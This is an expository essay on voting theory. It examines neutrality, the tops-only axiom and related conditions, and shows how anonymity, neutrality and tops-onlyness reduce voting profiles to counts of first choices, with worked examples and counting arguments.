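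Paul Samuelson attacked pairwise neutrality with an example that Feldman and Serrano retell. Two people each want as many as possible of 100 chocolates. Many observers would rather give 99 to person 1 and one to person 2 than give all 100 to person 1. But if society sides with person 2 on that choice, pairwise neutrality requires it to side with person 2 whenever the two disagree, so it should give person 2 all 100.

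Feldman and Serrano reply that society could call the first two divisions equally good, and that the property deserves to be taken seriously because important procedures such as majority voting have it. The first reply has a serious drawback, because society must then call every division equally good, so an even split would be no better than giving everything to one person. Ordinary neutrality avoids this problem. For example, a rule that judges each division by the lower of its places in the two people's rankings ignores names, but it ranks 99–1 above 100–0 and puts 50–50 first.

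### Equal numbers of wins

Ozkes and Sanver propose a weaker condition than neutrality for resolute rules, partly because anonymity and neutrality together can make a single winner impossible. A rule is consequentially neutral if each alternative wins at the same number of profiles. Every neutral resolute rule has this property, because each alternative wins at (*m* − 1)! of the *m*! renamings of any profile.

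The smallest case shows that the converse is false. Two voters and two alternatives give four profiles and 16 resolute rules. In six of these rules, each alternative wins in two profiles. Four of the six are neutral, and each of these depends on a single voter, always electing that voter's first choice or always electing their last. The other two are anonymous but not neutral. One elects *a* if the voters agree and *b* if they disagree, and the other does the reverse. Equal totals also don't guarantee sensible outcomes, since the first of these two rules elects *a* even when both voters prefer *b*.

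Ozkes and Sanver also find examples with more desirable properties. One is a rule for two voters and four alternatives that elects the voters' shared top if there is one. If their tops differ, the alphabetically earlier top wins when the voters rank the other two alternatives in the same order, and the later top wins when they don't. These two cases are equally common across the profiles, so every alternative wins equally often. The rule is also anonymous and Pareto-efficient. But it is not neutral, because it elects *a* at the profile (*abcd*, *bacd*) and again after *a* and *b* swap names, when a neutral rule would elect *b*.

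A proof therefore cannot replace neutrality with equal totals. If *a* wins at some profile, neutrality determines the winner at every profile obtained by renaming the alternatives, whereas consequential neutrality doesn't determine the winner at any one of them. With three voters and three alternatives, consequential neutrality requires only that each alternative win at 72 of the 216 profiles. More than 10¹⁰⁰ rules meet this requirement, compared with about 10¹⁷ neutral ones.

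### When alternatives should count differently

The case for neutrality is that no alternative should have an advantage before anyone votes. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give the example of a city planner who can build an opera house, a school or a park. Residents may value these very differently, but it is reasonable to assume that the planner has no preference among them, so any advantage for one project should come from the residents' valuations.

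Sometimes the alternatives differ in ways that matter legally or morally. People usually think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A jury rule that acquits unless at least ten of twelve jurors vote to convict reflects this, since the jury acquits whether eight jurors vote to convict or eight vote to acquit. Przeworski calls such reasons prudential and extends them to risky innovations, where a group may prefer the status quo. Dasgupta and Maskin find neutrality hard to dispute in political elections but accept that changing a constitution might require overwhelming support.

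Goodin and List reply as they do for anonymity. They defend the condition only for regular elections, and name some jury decisions and some referendums with a bias towards the status quo as possible exceptions. This reply is convincing for candidates with equal legal standing. It helps the city planner less if the city has a legal duty to provide school places, because someone must first decide whether that duty should affect the vote or only the list of options.

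A bias between alternatives also favours some people over others. The three-fifths rule for spending is anonymous, but 41 opponents can defeat 59 supporters, so those who are content with current spending benefit every time. Their advantage depends on what counts as the default. A law with 55 per cent support lapses if renewing it takes three-fifths of the votes, but the same law with no expiry date survives with 41 per cent support if repealing it takes three-fifths.

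## Tops-onlyness: ignoring everything below the first choice

A voting rule is tops-only if two profiles in which every voter has the same top always give the same outcome. Write *t*(*P*ᵢ) for the top of voter *i*'s ranking. A rule *f* is tops-only if

*f*(*P*) = *f*(*Q*) whenever *t*(*P*ᵢ) = *t*(*Q*ᵢ) for every voter *i*.

The comparison is voter by voter, so the outcome can still depend on who ranks what first, but not on anything lower in the rankings. A tops-only rule can therefore use the list of tops (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) instead of the full profile. With five voters and three alternatives, there are 3⁵ = 243 such lists and 7,776 profiles, so each list corresponds to 32 profiles. With ten voters and four alternatives, there are 1,048,576 lists and about 6.3 × 10¹³ profiles.

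With two alternatives every rule is tops-only, because a voter's top fixes the whole ranking, as Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti point out in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026). Restricting the domain can also weaken the axiom. In the firehouse example, a voter whose top is the low or the high budget can have only one single-peaked ranking. A tops-only rule therefore ignores information only from voters whose top is the middling budget, since they can rank the other two in either order.

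### Which rules pass

Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is tops-only because it uses only the voters' first choices. A dictatorship is tops-only because it uses only one voter's first choice, and so is a rule that always elects *a*, because it ignores the ballots. The uniform random dictatorship is also tops-only, since the first choices determine each alternative's probability of winning.

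A single pair of profiles with the same tops and different winners is enough to show that a rule fails.

| Rule | One profile | Winner | Another with the same tops | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | voters 1–3 *abc*, voters 4–5 *bca* | *b* | voters 1–3 *acb*, voters 4–5 *bca* | *a* |
| Plurality with runoff | voter 1 *cab*, voters 2–3 *abc*, voters 4–5 *bac* | *a* | voter 1 *cba*, the others unchanged | *b* |
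| Plurality, ties broken by voter 1's ranking | as for the runoff | *a* | as for the runoff | *b* |

Under Borda's rule, moving *c* above *b* on three ballots changes the scores of *a*, *b* and *c* from 6, 7 and 2 to 6, 4 and 5.

Plurality with runoff elects an alternative that has more than half of the first places. If no alternative does, the two with the most first places go to a second round, and the one that more voters rank above the other wins. In the example, *a* and *b* have two first places each and *c* has one, so *a* and *b* go to the second round. Voter 1 ranks *c* first, so voter 1's second choice decides the winner.

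The same pair of profiles shows that plurality is not tops-only when voter 1 breaks ties. Plurality gives a tie between *a* and *b*, and voter 1, whose top is neither of them, breaks it by their second choice. Whether a plurality rule is tops-only therefore depends on its tie-breaking method. Alphabetical tie-breaking makes the rule tops-only but violates neutrality. If we instead go through the voters in numerical order and elect the first top that is among the tied alternatives, the rule is both tops-only and neutral, but not anonymous.

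### Conditions that are easy to confuse with it

The winner under a tops-only rule need not be anyone's first choice. For example, the status-quo rule elects an alternative if every voter ranks it first, and otherwise elects a fixed alternative. This rule is tops-only and satisfies unanimity. If the fixed alternative is *c*, then *c* wins in the original five-voter profile, where three voters have *abc* and two have *bca*, even though no voter ranks *c* first and all five prefer *b* to *c*.

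Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, gives a stranger example, with the alternatives numbered *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2. If all voters have the same top, it wins. Otherwise the rule adds the numbers of the voters' tops, divides by 3 and elects the alternative whose number is the remainder. In the five-voter profile the total is 2, so *c* wins. If voter 3 switches first choice from *a* to *b*, the total becomes 3, the remainder is 0 and *a* wins, even though it has lost a first place. This rule is tops-only, anonymous and unanimous, so those three conditions do not guarantee that first places help an alternative.

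Electing nobody's first choice can also be a sensible compromise. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, discuss median rules for alternatives that lie along a line. Such a rule elects the median of the *n* voters' tops and *n* − 1 fixed ballots that the designer chooses in advance. Suppose two voters choose the firehouse budget and the one fixed ballot is for the middle amount. If one voter's top is the low budget and the other's is the high one, the middle budget wins. With single-peaked preferences, each voter prefers the middle budget to the other's top.

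Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that, on the universal domain, a tops-only resolute rule is Pareto-efficient exactly when it always elects some voter's top. If the winner is someone's top, no alternative can dominate it, because that voter likes nothing better. If the winner *w* is nobody's top, let *z* be any alternative that some voter ranks first, and change the ballots so that each voter keeps their top and puts *z* directly below it, unless *z* is already first. The tops are the same, so *w* still wins even though everyone now ranks *z* above *w*, and the rule is not Pareto-efficient.

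A rule that always elects some voter's first choice satisfies unanimity, because when all voters share a first choice, the rule can elect nothing else. The status-quo rule shows that the converse is false. Neither condition implies tops-onlyness.

| Rule | Tops-only | Always elects someone's top | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, alphabetical tie-breaking | yes | yes | yes |
| Status-quo rule | yes | no | yes |
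| Always elect *a* | yes | no | no |
| Plurality with runoff, alphabetical tie-breaking | no | yes | yes |
| Borda, alphabetical tie-breaking | no | no | yes |

For Borda's entry in the middle column, suppose two voters have the rankings *bac* and *cab*. All three alternatives score 2 points, so the tie-break elects *a*, which neither voter ranks first.

Tops-onlyness is different from having a ballot with room for only one name. Goodin and List distinguish the balloting procedure, which collects information from the voters, from the aggregation procedure, which turns it into a decision. Officials could collect full rankings and count only the first places, which would be a tops-only rule with a detailed ballot. They could also ask each voter to name only their least-liked alternative and elect the one named least often. That rule uses a one-name ballot but is not tops-only. It elects *b*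 in the first of the two profiles that showed Borda's failure and *c* in the second. France's two-round elections use a one-name ballot in each round, and they fail the axiom for the same reason as plurality with runoff.

The name on the ballot may not be the voter's favourite. Under plurality, as Goodin and List note, voters have an incentive to choose between the two alternatives they think most likely to win. Suppose *a* and *b* are level and voter 1's favourite is *c*. Voter 1 may well vote for *a* if their true ranking is *cab* and for *b* if it is *cba*. The result then depends on voter 1's second choice, although the counting rule is tops-only. Tops-onlyness concerns how the outcome responds to the rankings that voters submit. If they can submit only one name, no rule can violate the axiom, because the ballots contain no lower choices to ignore.

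### Favourites among the alternatives that can win

Some definitions of tops-onlyness are based on each voter's favourite within the range of the rule, which is the set of alternatives that win at some profile. The version in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property* (Weymark, 2004) requires two profiles to have the same outcome if each voter's favourite within the range is the same in both.

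Majority voting between two fixed alternatives *a* and *b* satisfies Weymark's version but not the plain one. Its range is {*a*, *b*}, and the outcome depends only on each voter's favourite in that set, which is the one they rank higher. But the outcome can change even when every voter's top stays the same. If voter 1 has the ranking *cab*, voters 2 and 3 have *abc*, and voters 4 and 5 have *bac*, then *a* wins by 3 to 2. If voter 1 switches to *cba*, which still has *c* at the top, *b* wins by 3 to 2.

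A rule can also satisfy the plain version and fail Weymark's. Suppose *a* wins if voter 1 ranks *c* first, and *b* wins otherwise. The winner depends only on voter 1's first choice. But voter 1 prefers *b* to *a* in both *cba* and *bca*, and *a* wins under *cba* while *b* wins under *bca*.

The two definitions are equivalent if every alternative can win. This is true under any neutral rule, because renaming the alternatives can turn any winner into any other.

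Even without neutrality, Weymark's version can imply the plain one if the domain is restricted. Suppose the council can afford only the low or the middling firehouse budget. With single-peaked preferences, a voter whose top is the high budget must prefer the middling one to the low one, so the top determines the favourite within the range. On the universal domain it does not, because a voter who ranks *c* first may rank *a* and *b* either way.

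### Reasons for ignoring the rest

The most practical argument for tops-onlyness is that it gives voters and officials less to do. With ten candidates, a voter can name a favourite in ten ways but can rank them all in 3,628,800. Theorists have another reason to be interested in tops-only rules, because on many domains every strategy-proof and unanimous rule is tops-only.

Sato, in *Informational requirements of social choice rules*, turns the practical argument into a theorem. He allows each voter to send one of a fixed set of messages, each of which may cover many rankings, and defines the informational size of a rule as the total number of possible messages, summed over the voters. With five voters and three alternatives the sizes are:

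| Rule | Messages | Informational size |
|---|---|---|
| Always elect *a* | one for each voter | 5 |
| Dictatorship | three for the dictator, one for everyone else | 7 |
| Plurality | three for each voter | 15 |
| Borda | six for each voter | 30 |

Sato then shows that the minimum of this number for set-valued rules that are anonymous, neutral and not constant is *nm*, the size of plurality. A rule reaches this minimum only if each voter's message identifies the alternative in one particular position of their ranking, such as second place, and the position is the same for everyone. If raising a winner on some ballots can also never make it lose, the position must be first or last. Pareto efficiency rules out last place when there are at least three alternatives. For instance, if every voter ranks the alternatives *abc*, neither *a* nor *b* has any last places, so a rule based on last places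 treats them alike although everyone prefers *a* to *b*.

Here tops-onlyness is a conclusion, and it depends on how much one values a small number of messages and on what else is required of the rule. A sequel, *Informational requirements of social choice rules to avoid the Condorcet loser* (Sato, 2016), adds the condition that an alternative must never win if it loses to every other in pairwise majority comparisons. The rule with the smallest informational size is then either plurality or plurality with runoff, depending on the numbers of voters and alternatives, and the runoff requires more information than voters' first choices.

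*Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) offers a different argument, about the order in which voters see the alternatives. In its model, a voter looks at the alternatives one at a time and keeps one only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have seen so far. The ballot ranks the alternatives the voter kept.

| Order of presentation | Ballot |
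|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *ab* |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | *abc* |

A voter's favourite always heads the ballot, but whoever designs the voting interface can change everything below it by choosing the order in which voters see the alternatives. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that this order never affects the outcome if and only if the rule is tops-only. A tops-only rule is unaffected because the order never changes a top. For the converse, any two sets of ballots with the same tops could have come from voters who saw the alternatives from worst to best. If the same voters had seen them from best to worst, each ballot would have listed only its top, and the two sets would have been identical. So if the order doesn't affect the outcome, both original sets must give the same outcome as these shorter ballots.

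The argument for discarding the lower rankings is strongest for online platforms that show proposals one after another, and much weaker for printed ballots that show all the candidates together. It also assumes an extreme form of the bias, in which a voter never records an alternative worse than one already seen.

Simple ballots also help people who want to manipulate the vote. Under a tops-only rule, predicting someone's vote only requires knowing their first choice, which Yoshimura notes people may learn from conversation or public declarations. Suppose a voter whose true ranking is *abc* faces the status-quo rule with *c* as the status quo. If this voter learns that even one other person will vote for *b*, then *a* can no longer win, however large the electorate. Switching to *b* can't make the result worse for this voter, and it secures *b* if everyone else votes for *b*.

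### Why dislikes might matter

Borda argued in 1784 that a just election must let voters rank each candidate against each of the others. Michael Dummett, a philosopher who wrote two books on voting, held that the number of voters who think a candidate is the worst is "no less important" than the number who think that candidate is the best.

Goodin and List quote an example from Peter Fishburn that shows what tops-only rules ignore. Of 100 voters, 34 have the ranking *abc*, 33 have *bca* and 33 have *cba*. Plurality elects *a*, although 66 voters rank it last and no one ranks *b* last. If those 66 voters move *a* up to second place, 33 have *bac* and 33 have *cab*. Nobody ranks *a* last any more, but the first choices are unchanged, so a tops-only rule must give the same outcome as before. Replacing plurality with a tops-only rule that elects *b* in the first case would not help, because it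 would also elect *b* in the second, where 67 voters prefer *a* to *b*.

Goodin and List reply that such criticisms apply to one-name ballots, and that plurality is still the right way to count those ballots once a society has chosen them. This is a good defence of plurality in countries that collect only one name, but it does not justify tops-onlyness as an axiom for rules that could use full rankings, because the axiom requires discarding available information about dislikes.

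In *Voting with Partial Orders*, Endriss and Fioravanti (2024) acknowledge that tops-onlyness is "a purely technical property" with no immediate normative appeal. They derive it from a condition they find more attractive. In their setting, voters may leave some alternatives unranked against each other and so have several tops. The condition is that if a voter changes their ranking without adding any tops, the only winners that may lose are those the voter dropped from their tops. If the voter's tops stay the same, every winner must therefore remain a winner. The same holds when the change is reversed, so profiles with the same tops have the same winners.

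The derivation gives little independent support for tops-onlyness when rankings are strict. Each voter then has exactly one top alternative and cannot drop it without adding another, so the condition applies only when the top alternative stays the same. In that case it amounts to tops-onlyness. Anyone who thinks that moving *a* from second place to last should count against *a* will reject both the condition and tops-onlyness.

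Endriss and Fioravanti call a rule bottoms-only if it depends only on each voter's lowest-ranked alternatives. The best-known example is antiplurality, which elects the alternative that the fewest voters rank last. It elects *b* in Fishburn's example, but it ignores voters' first choices.

Another variant applies to elections that fill *k* seats. Gassi and Steffen (2024), in *Multi-winner rules analogous to the Plurality rule*, require the outcome to depend only on the set of candidates in each voter's first *k* places. With one seat, this is tops-onlyness. In their example with two seats, five voters rank their top two candidates *ab*, *bc*, *cb*, *ad* and *ae*. Counting how often each candidate appears elects *a* and *b*, with three appearances each. Counting pairs instead elects *b* and *c*, the only pair that two voters share. Both methods treat *bc* and *cb* as the same, so neither takes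 into account which candidate a voter ranks first.

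## The reduction step by step: from profiles to counts of first choices

Three voters and three alternatives give 216 profiles, but a proof about rules that are tops-only, anonymous and neutral needs to cover only three of them. The axioms can be applied in any order, though the counting is simplest if tops-onlyness comes first.

Tops-onlyness lets us replace each ranking with its top alternative. Each of the three voters has three possible tops, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lists of tops remain. Each list stands for 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles, because each voter can order the other two alternatives in two ways.

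Under anonymity, the outcome does not depend on which voter has which top, so we can replace the list of tops with the count vector, which lists how many voters put *a*, *b* and *c* first. The lists (*a*, *a*, *b*), (*a*, *b*, *a*) and (*b*, *a*, *a*) all have the count vector (2, 1, 0). Three voters and three alternatives give ten count vectors. In general, *n* voters and *m* alternatives give C(*n* + *m* − 1, *m* − 1), the number of ways to distribute *n* identical first places among *m* alternatives.

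By neutrality, we can ignore which alternative has which count, as long as we rename the winners along with the alternatives. We therefore sort the counts from largest to smallest and call the result a sorted type. For example, the count vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) have the same sorted type.

| Sorted type | Count vectors | Lists of tops | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 24 |
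| (2, 1, 0) | 6 | 18 | 144 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 6 | 48 |
| Total | 10 | 27 | 216 |

The saving grows quickly with the size of the election.

| Voters | Alternatives | Profiles | Lists of tops | Count vectors | Sorted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 216 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 7,776 | 243 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | about 6.3 × 10¹³ | 1,048,576 | 286 | 23 |

### The same count without tops-onlyness

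Anonymity and neutrality alone give a much smaller reduction. For three voters and three alternatives, anonymity reduces the 216 profiles to 56 tallies, which record how many voters hold each full ranking. Neutrality then groups tallies that differ only in the names of the alternatives. Three alternatives can be renamed in six ways, but the groups cannot all contain six tallies because 56 is not divisible by six.

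Eğecioğlu and Giritligil, in *The Impartial, Anonymous, and Neutral Culture Model*, illustrate the problem with an example of two voters and two alternatives. There are three tallies: both voters prefer *a*, both prefer *b*, or they disagree. Swapping the names of the alternatives exchanges the first two tallies and leaves the third unchanged, so there are two groups, not the 3/2 that dividing by 2! would give. Dividing by *m*! gives the right answer only if *n* and *m*! have no common factor greater than 1. It works for the five-voter example, where the 252 tallies form 252/6 = 42 groups.

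The general method is Burnside's lemma. The number of groups equals the average, over all renamings, of the number of tallies that the renaming leaves unchanged. For three voters and three alternatives:

- Keeping all the names leaves all 56 tallies unchanged.
- Swapping two alternatives leaves none unchanged. If the swap is of *a* and *b*, it pairs *abc* with *bac*, *acb* with *bca*, and *cab* with *cba*. An unchanged tally would need equally many voters on both sides of each pair, which is impossible with an odd number of voters.
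- Renaming in a cycle (*a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *a*, or the reverse) leaves two unchanged. One has a voter each for *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and the other has a voter each for *acb*, *bac* and *cba*.

There are three swaps and two cycles, so the number of groups is (56 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 2)/6 = (56 + 0 + 4)/6 = 10.

Eğecioğlu (2009), in *Uniform Generation of Anonymous and Neutral Preference Profiles for Social Choice Rules*, derives a formula for any number of voters and alternatives. With three alternatives it is

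C(*n* + 5, 5)/6 + C(*n*/2 + 2, 2)/2 + C(*n*/3 + 1, 1)/3,

where a term counts as zero if *n*/2 or *n*/3 in it is not a whole number. For ten voters and four alternatives, the corresponding formula gives 3,858,348 groups, compared with 23 sorted types. A fifth alternative raises the number of groups to about two trillion and the number of sorted types to 30. Most of the saving therefore comes from tops-onlyness, which is also the hardest of the three axioms to defend.

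Tops-onlyness merges the ten groups for three voters into three, one for each sorted type. Two of the groups have type (3, 0, 0), six have (2, 1, 0) and two have (1, 1, 1). One of the groups with type (1, 1, 1) consists of the Condorcet cycles, such as *abc*, *bca*, *cab*. The other contains profiles such as *abc*, *bac*, *cab*, in which *a* beats each rival by 2 votes to 1. A tops-only rule gives the same result for both of these profiles, although only the second has a Condorcet winner.

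The sizes of the groups don't matter in a proof that something always happens, because checking one member of each group is enough, but they do matter for claims about how often something happens. With three voters and three alternatives, a Condorcet winner exists at 204 of the 216 profiles (94.4 per cent), at 54 of the 56 tallies (96.4 per cent) and in 9 of the 10 groups (90 per cent). All three percentages are correct, but the first gives equal weight to each profile, the second to each tally and the third to each group. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil propose drawing the groups with equal probability when comparing voting rules, which gives a rare pattern of preferences as much weight as a common one.

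### Which rules remain

The reduction also describes exactly which set-valued rules satisfy the three axioms. An equal-count group is the set of all alternatives with a given number of first places, which may be zero. A set-valued rule is tops-only, anonymous and neutral if and only if the count vector determines the winners, the winners always form a union of equal-count groups, and permuting the counts among the alternatives permutes the winners in the same way.

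Suppose that *f* satisfies the three axioms and that the profiles *P* and *Q* have the same count vector. Each alternative is the top of as many voters in *P* as in *Q*, so some permutation π of the ballots among voters turns *P* into a profile π*P* in which every voter has the same top as in *Q*. Anonymity gives *f*(*P*) = *f*(π*P*), and tops-onlyness gives *f*(π*P*) = *f*(*Q*). The winners therefore depend only on the count vector *c*, and we can write them as *g*(*c*).

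A renaming σ moves each count to the new name. Write σ*c* for the count vector in which σ(*x*) has the count that *x* had in *c*. By neutrality,

*g*(σ*c*) = σ(*g*(*c*)).

Goodin and List use the same equation for one-name ballots in their proof about plurality.

Suppose *x* and *y* have the same count, and let σ swap them. The counts stay the same, so σ*c* = *c* and *g*(*c*) = σ(*g*(*c*)). If *x* wins, *y* must win too. Alternatives with the same count therefore either all win or all lose. Xia applies the same argument to full tallies, where it forces fewer ties because fewer renamings leave a full tally unchanged.

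If two count vectors have the same sorted type, renaming the alternatives turns one into the other, so the winners at one determine the winners at the other. For example, if *a* wins with two first places at (2, 1, 0), then *c* wins with two at (0, 1, 2). If several renamings turn one vector into the other, they all give the same winners, because each sends alternatives with a given count to alternatives with the same count.

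Conversely, a rule satisfies the three axioms if it is built by choosing, for each sorted type, one or more of the counts that occur in it and letting all alternatives with those counts win. Exchanging ballots or reordering the lower choices leaves the counts unchanged, and each alternative keeps its count when the alternatives are renamed.

If *k* different counts occur in a sorted type, the rule has 2ᵏ − 1 choices there, one for each non-empty set of groups. The choices at different types are independent, so the number of rules is the product of 2ᵏ − 1 over all sorted types.

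| Sorted type | Equal-count groups | Possible winners | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | the shared top; the other two | the shared top, the other two, or all three | 3 |
| (2, 1, 0) | three groups of one | any non-empty set | 7 |
| (1, 1, 1) | all three together | all three | 1 |

With three voters and three alternatives, 3 × 7 × 1 = 21 set-valued rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and tops-onlyness. Without any axioms there are 7²¹⁶ rules, more than 10¹⁸². Tops-onlyness alone leaves 7²⁷, about 6.6 × 10²², and adding anonymity leaves 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249. Anonymity and neutrality without tops-onlyness leave 7⁹ = 40,353,607.

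Plurality is the rule among the 21 that elects the alternative with the most first places and declares a tie at (1, 1, 1). All 21 rules return that three-way tie, so none of them is resolute. The three axioms also allow some perverse rules, such as the one that elects the alternatives nobody ranks first whenever there are any.

Many rules can satisfy the axioms even when there are few cases to check. With five voters and three alternatives, 1,323 rules satisfy them. With ten voters and four alternatives, about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ rules do, although a proof about any one of them needs to check only 23 sorted types.

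### "Without loss of generality"

Proofs in voting theory often use "without loss of generality, let *a* have the most first places" or "without loss of generality, *a* wins" to reduce several cases to one. The justification can be a symmetric rule, a symmetric profile or averaging, and confusing these can make a proof wrong.

If the theorem assumes neutrality, we can name the alternatives as we like in the proof, since the outcome under one set of names determines the outcome under any other. We can use the name *a* for the alternative with the most first places or for a winner, but generally not for both at once. At the sorted type (2, 1, 0), doing both would assume that the alternative with two first places wins. A proof that also assumes it is the only winner covers just 3 of the 21 rules.

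This use of the phrase requires the axiom as a hypothesis, and a theorem that is true with this hypothesis can be false without it. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, study set-valued rules that elect the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. They ask whether such a rule can satisfy reinforcement, which requires that if two separate groups of voters have winners in common, exactly those winners win when the groups vote together.

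If the rule must also be anonymous and neutral, five voters are enough for a contradiction. The first two voters have *abc* and *bac*. If *c* were a winner here, adding a voter with *cab*, who alone would elect *c*, should keep *c* among the winners. But *a* is the Condorcet winner of those three ballots, so *c* loses at the two-voter profile, and by symmetry *a* and *b* both win. The other three voters form the cycle *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, where all three alternatives win by symmetry. Reinforcement then requires *a* and *b* to tie when the two profiles are combined. But *a* beats each rival by 3 votes to 2 in the combined profile, so it must win alone.

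Brandt and colleagues also construct an anonymous rule that is not neutral and meets both requirements for up to seven voters. So with five, six or seven voters, the impossibility holds only if neutrality is required. A proof that assumed neutrality for convenience would wrongly conclude that the impossibility also holds without it in these cases.

In a symmetric profile, where the alternatives play the same part, we can sometimes label the winner *a* without assuming neutrality. Brandt and colleagues do this in a proof for nine voters that assumes neither anonymity nor neutrality. Six voters form a double cycle, with two ballots each of *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Some alternative must win, and they call it *a*.

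Now three more voters arrive with *acb*, *acb* and *cab*, and *a* is the Condorcet winner among them. Reinforcement makes *a* a winner of the combined election. But among all nine voters, *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 5 votes to 4, so *c* must win alone, which is a contradiction.

If *b* had won in the double cycle, the same argument would work with the newcomers *bac*, *bac* and *abc*, and *a* would be the Condorcet winner of the nine. If *c* had won, the newcomers would be *cba*, *cba* and *bca*. The proof works however strongly the rule favours *a*, because it covers each possible winner, and the three cases differ only in names.

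In the five-voter profile with three ballots *abc* and two *bca*, *a* has three first places, *b* has two and *c* has none. We therefore can't say "some alternative wins, call it *a*", because that would treat wins by the alternatives with three, two and no first places as the same case.

**Averaging.** A theorem about the best possible lottery rule may assume anonymity and neutrality if any rule can be made anonymous and neutral without performing worse. That condition needs a separate argument.

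### Averaging over relabellings

Take any lottery rule *f*. Before applying it, exchange the ballots at random and rename the alternatives at random. Apply *f*, then undo the renaming so that the winner has its real name again. The resulting rule is

*f̄*(*P*) = (1/(*n*! *m*!)) × the sum of σ⁻¹(*f*(σπ*P*)) over all exchanges π and renamings σ.

The average is anonymous and neutral for any *f*, because every relabelling has the same weight. If *f* is the dictatorship of voter 1, the average is the uniform random dictatorship. If *f* always elects *a*, the average picks an alternative uniformly at random.

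Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, use this reduction to look for good strategy-proof lottery rules. In their model, each voter assigns utility 1 to their favourite, 0 to their last choice and something in between to the others. The score of a rule at a profile of utilities is the expected total utility of the winner divided by the highest total utility of any alternative. The rule's guarantee is its lowest score across all profiles.

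Averaging cannot lower the guarantee. The score of *f̄* at a profile is the average of the scores of *f* at the relabelled profiles, since exchanging utilities between voters or renaming alternatives does not change the totals. Each of those scores is at least the guarantee of *f*, so their average is too. Averaging also preserves strategy-proofness, because a voter does best by reporting truthfully under each fixed relabelling and therefore on average.

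Allan Gibbard had characterised the strategy-proof lottery rules that use only rankings, and Salvador Barberà had characterised the anonymous and neutral ones among them. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen combine these results with averaging, so they need to consider only mixtures of two kinds of rule. One draws a voter at random and elects one of that voter's *q* favourites at random. The other draws two alternatives at random, elects the one that at least *q* voters prefer, and tosses a coin if neither has that many. Finding the best rule then means finding the best mixing probabilities. With three alternatives and many voters, they find that the best guarantee lies between 0.616 and 0.641.

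The argument needs a symmetric criterion. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) sets out this condition for voters. A worst-case criterion is anonymous if the value it assigns to each alternative at a profile does not depend on who holds which preferences. For a criterion based on an average over profiles, the probability of a profile must also stay the same when voters swap preferences. If we instead judge rules by the probability that voter 1 gets their favourite, the dictatorship of voter 1 guarantees probability 1, but its average, the uniform random dictatorship, guarantees only 1/*n*.

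Averaging a resolute *f* also gives a lottery, so it cannot justify assuming symmetry in a theorem about resolute rules. Averaging does not preserve some desirable properties either. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which voters may be indifferent between alternatives.

Under a serial dictatorship, one voter narrows the alternatives to their favourites, a second voter narrows what is left, and so on in a fixed order. This rule is neutral, strategy-proof and efficient. Averaging over the order of the voters makes it anonymous. Consider four voters:

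| Voter | Best | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and *c* | – | *b* and *d* |
| 2 | *b* and *d* | – | *a* and *c* |
| 3 | *a* and *d* | *b* | *c* |
| 4 | *b* and *c* | *a* | *d* |

The averaged rule elects *a* and *b* with probability 7/24 each, and *c* and *d* with probability 5/24 each. Tossing a coin between *a* and *b* would be better, because every voter would still get one of their best alternatives with probability 1/2, and voters 3 and 4 would no longer have a 5/24 chance of getting their worst. The averaged rule is therefore inefficient, even though each serial dictatorship in the average is efficient.

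### Why averaging does not justify tops-onlyness

One could apply the same method to the lower rankings by keeping each voter's first choice, reordering the alternatives below it at random, and then applying a given lottery rule *f*. The resulting rule is tops-only, but it can be much worse than *f* because it replaces the voters' actual preferences among their lower choices with random ones.

Suppose two voters each have utility 1 for their first choice, 0.9 for their second and 0 for their third. Let *f* elect the alternative with the highest total, with a coin toss for ties. If voter 1's top is *a* and voter 2's is *b*, there are four possible profiles. At (*acb*, *bca*) *f* elects *c*, at (*acb*, *bac*) it elects *a*, at (*abc*, *bca*) it elects *b*, and at (*abc*, *bac*) it tosses a coin between *a* and *b*. At each of these profiles, the averaged rule therefore elects *c* with probability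 1/4 and *a* and *b* with probability 3/8 each.

| Actual preferences | Total under *f* | Expected total under the averaged rule |
|---|---|---|
| *acb*, *bca* | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| *abc*, *bac* | 1.9 | 1.425 |

In the first row, the averaged rule often misses a compromise that both voters like almost as much as their favourite. In the second, it sometimes elects the alternative that both like least. When a proof averages over renamings, it undoes each renaming so that the outcome suits the actual voters. Averaging over lower rankings has no such step, so an outcome that suited voters with *c* in second place is applied to voters with *c* in last place.

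Research on metric distortion shows how much worse a tops-only rule's winner can be than the best alternative. In this model, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and voters prefer alternatives that are closer to them. The voting rule uses only their rankings or parts of them. Its distortion is the worst possible ratio between the voters' expected total distance to the winner and their smallest total distance to any alternative, so 1 is the best possible value.

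According to *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026), Gross and colleagues showed that with *m* alternatives, no lottery rule that uses only first choices can guarantee a distortion below 3 − 2/*m*. Kempe's *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) gives a rule that achieves this bound.

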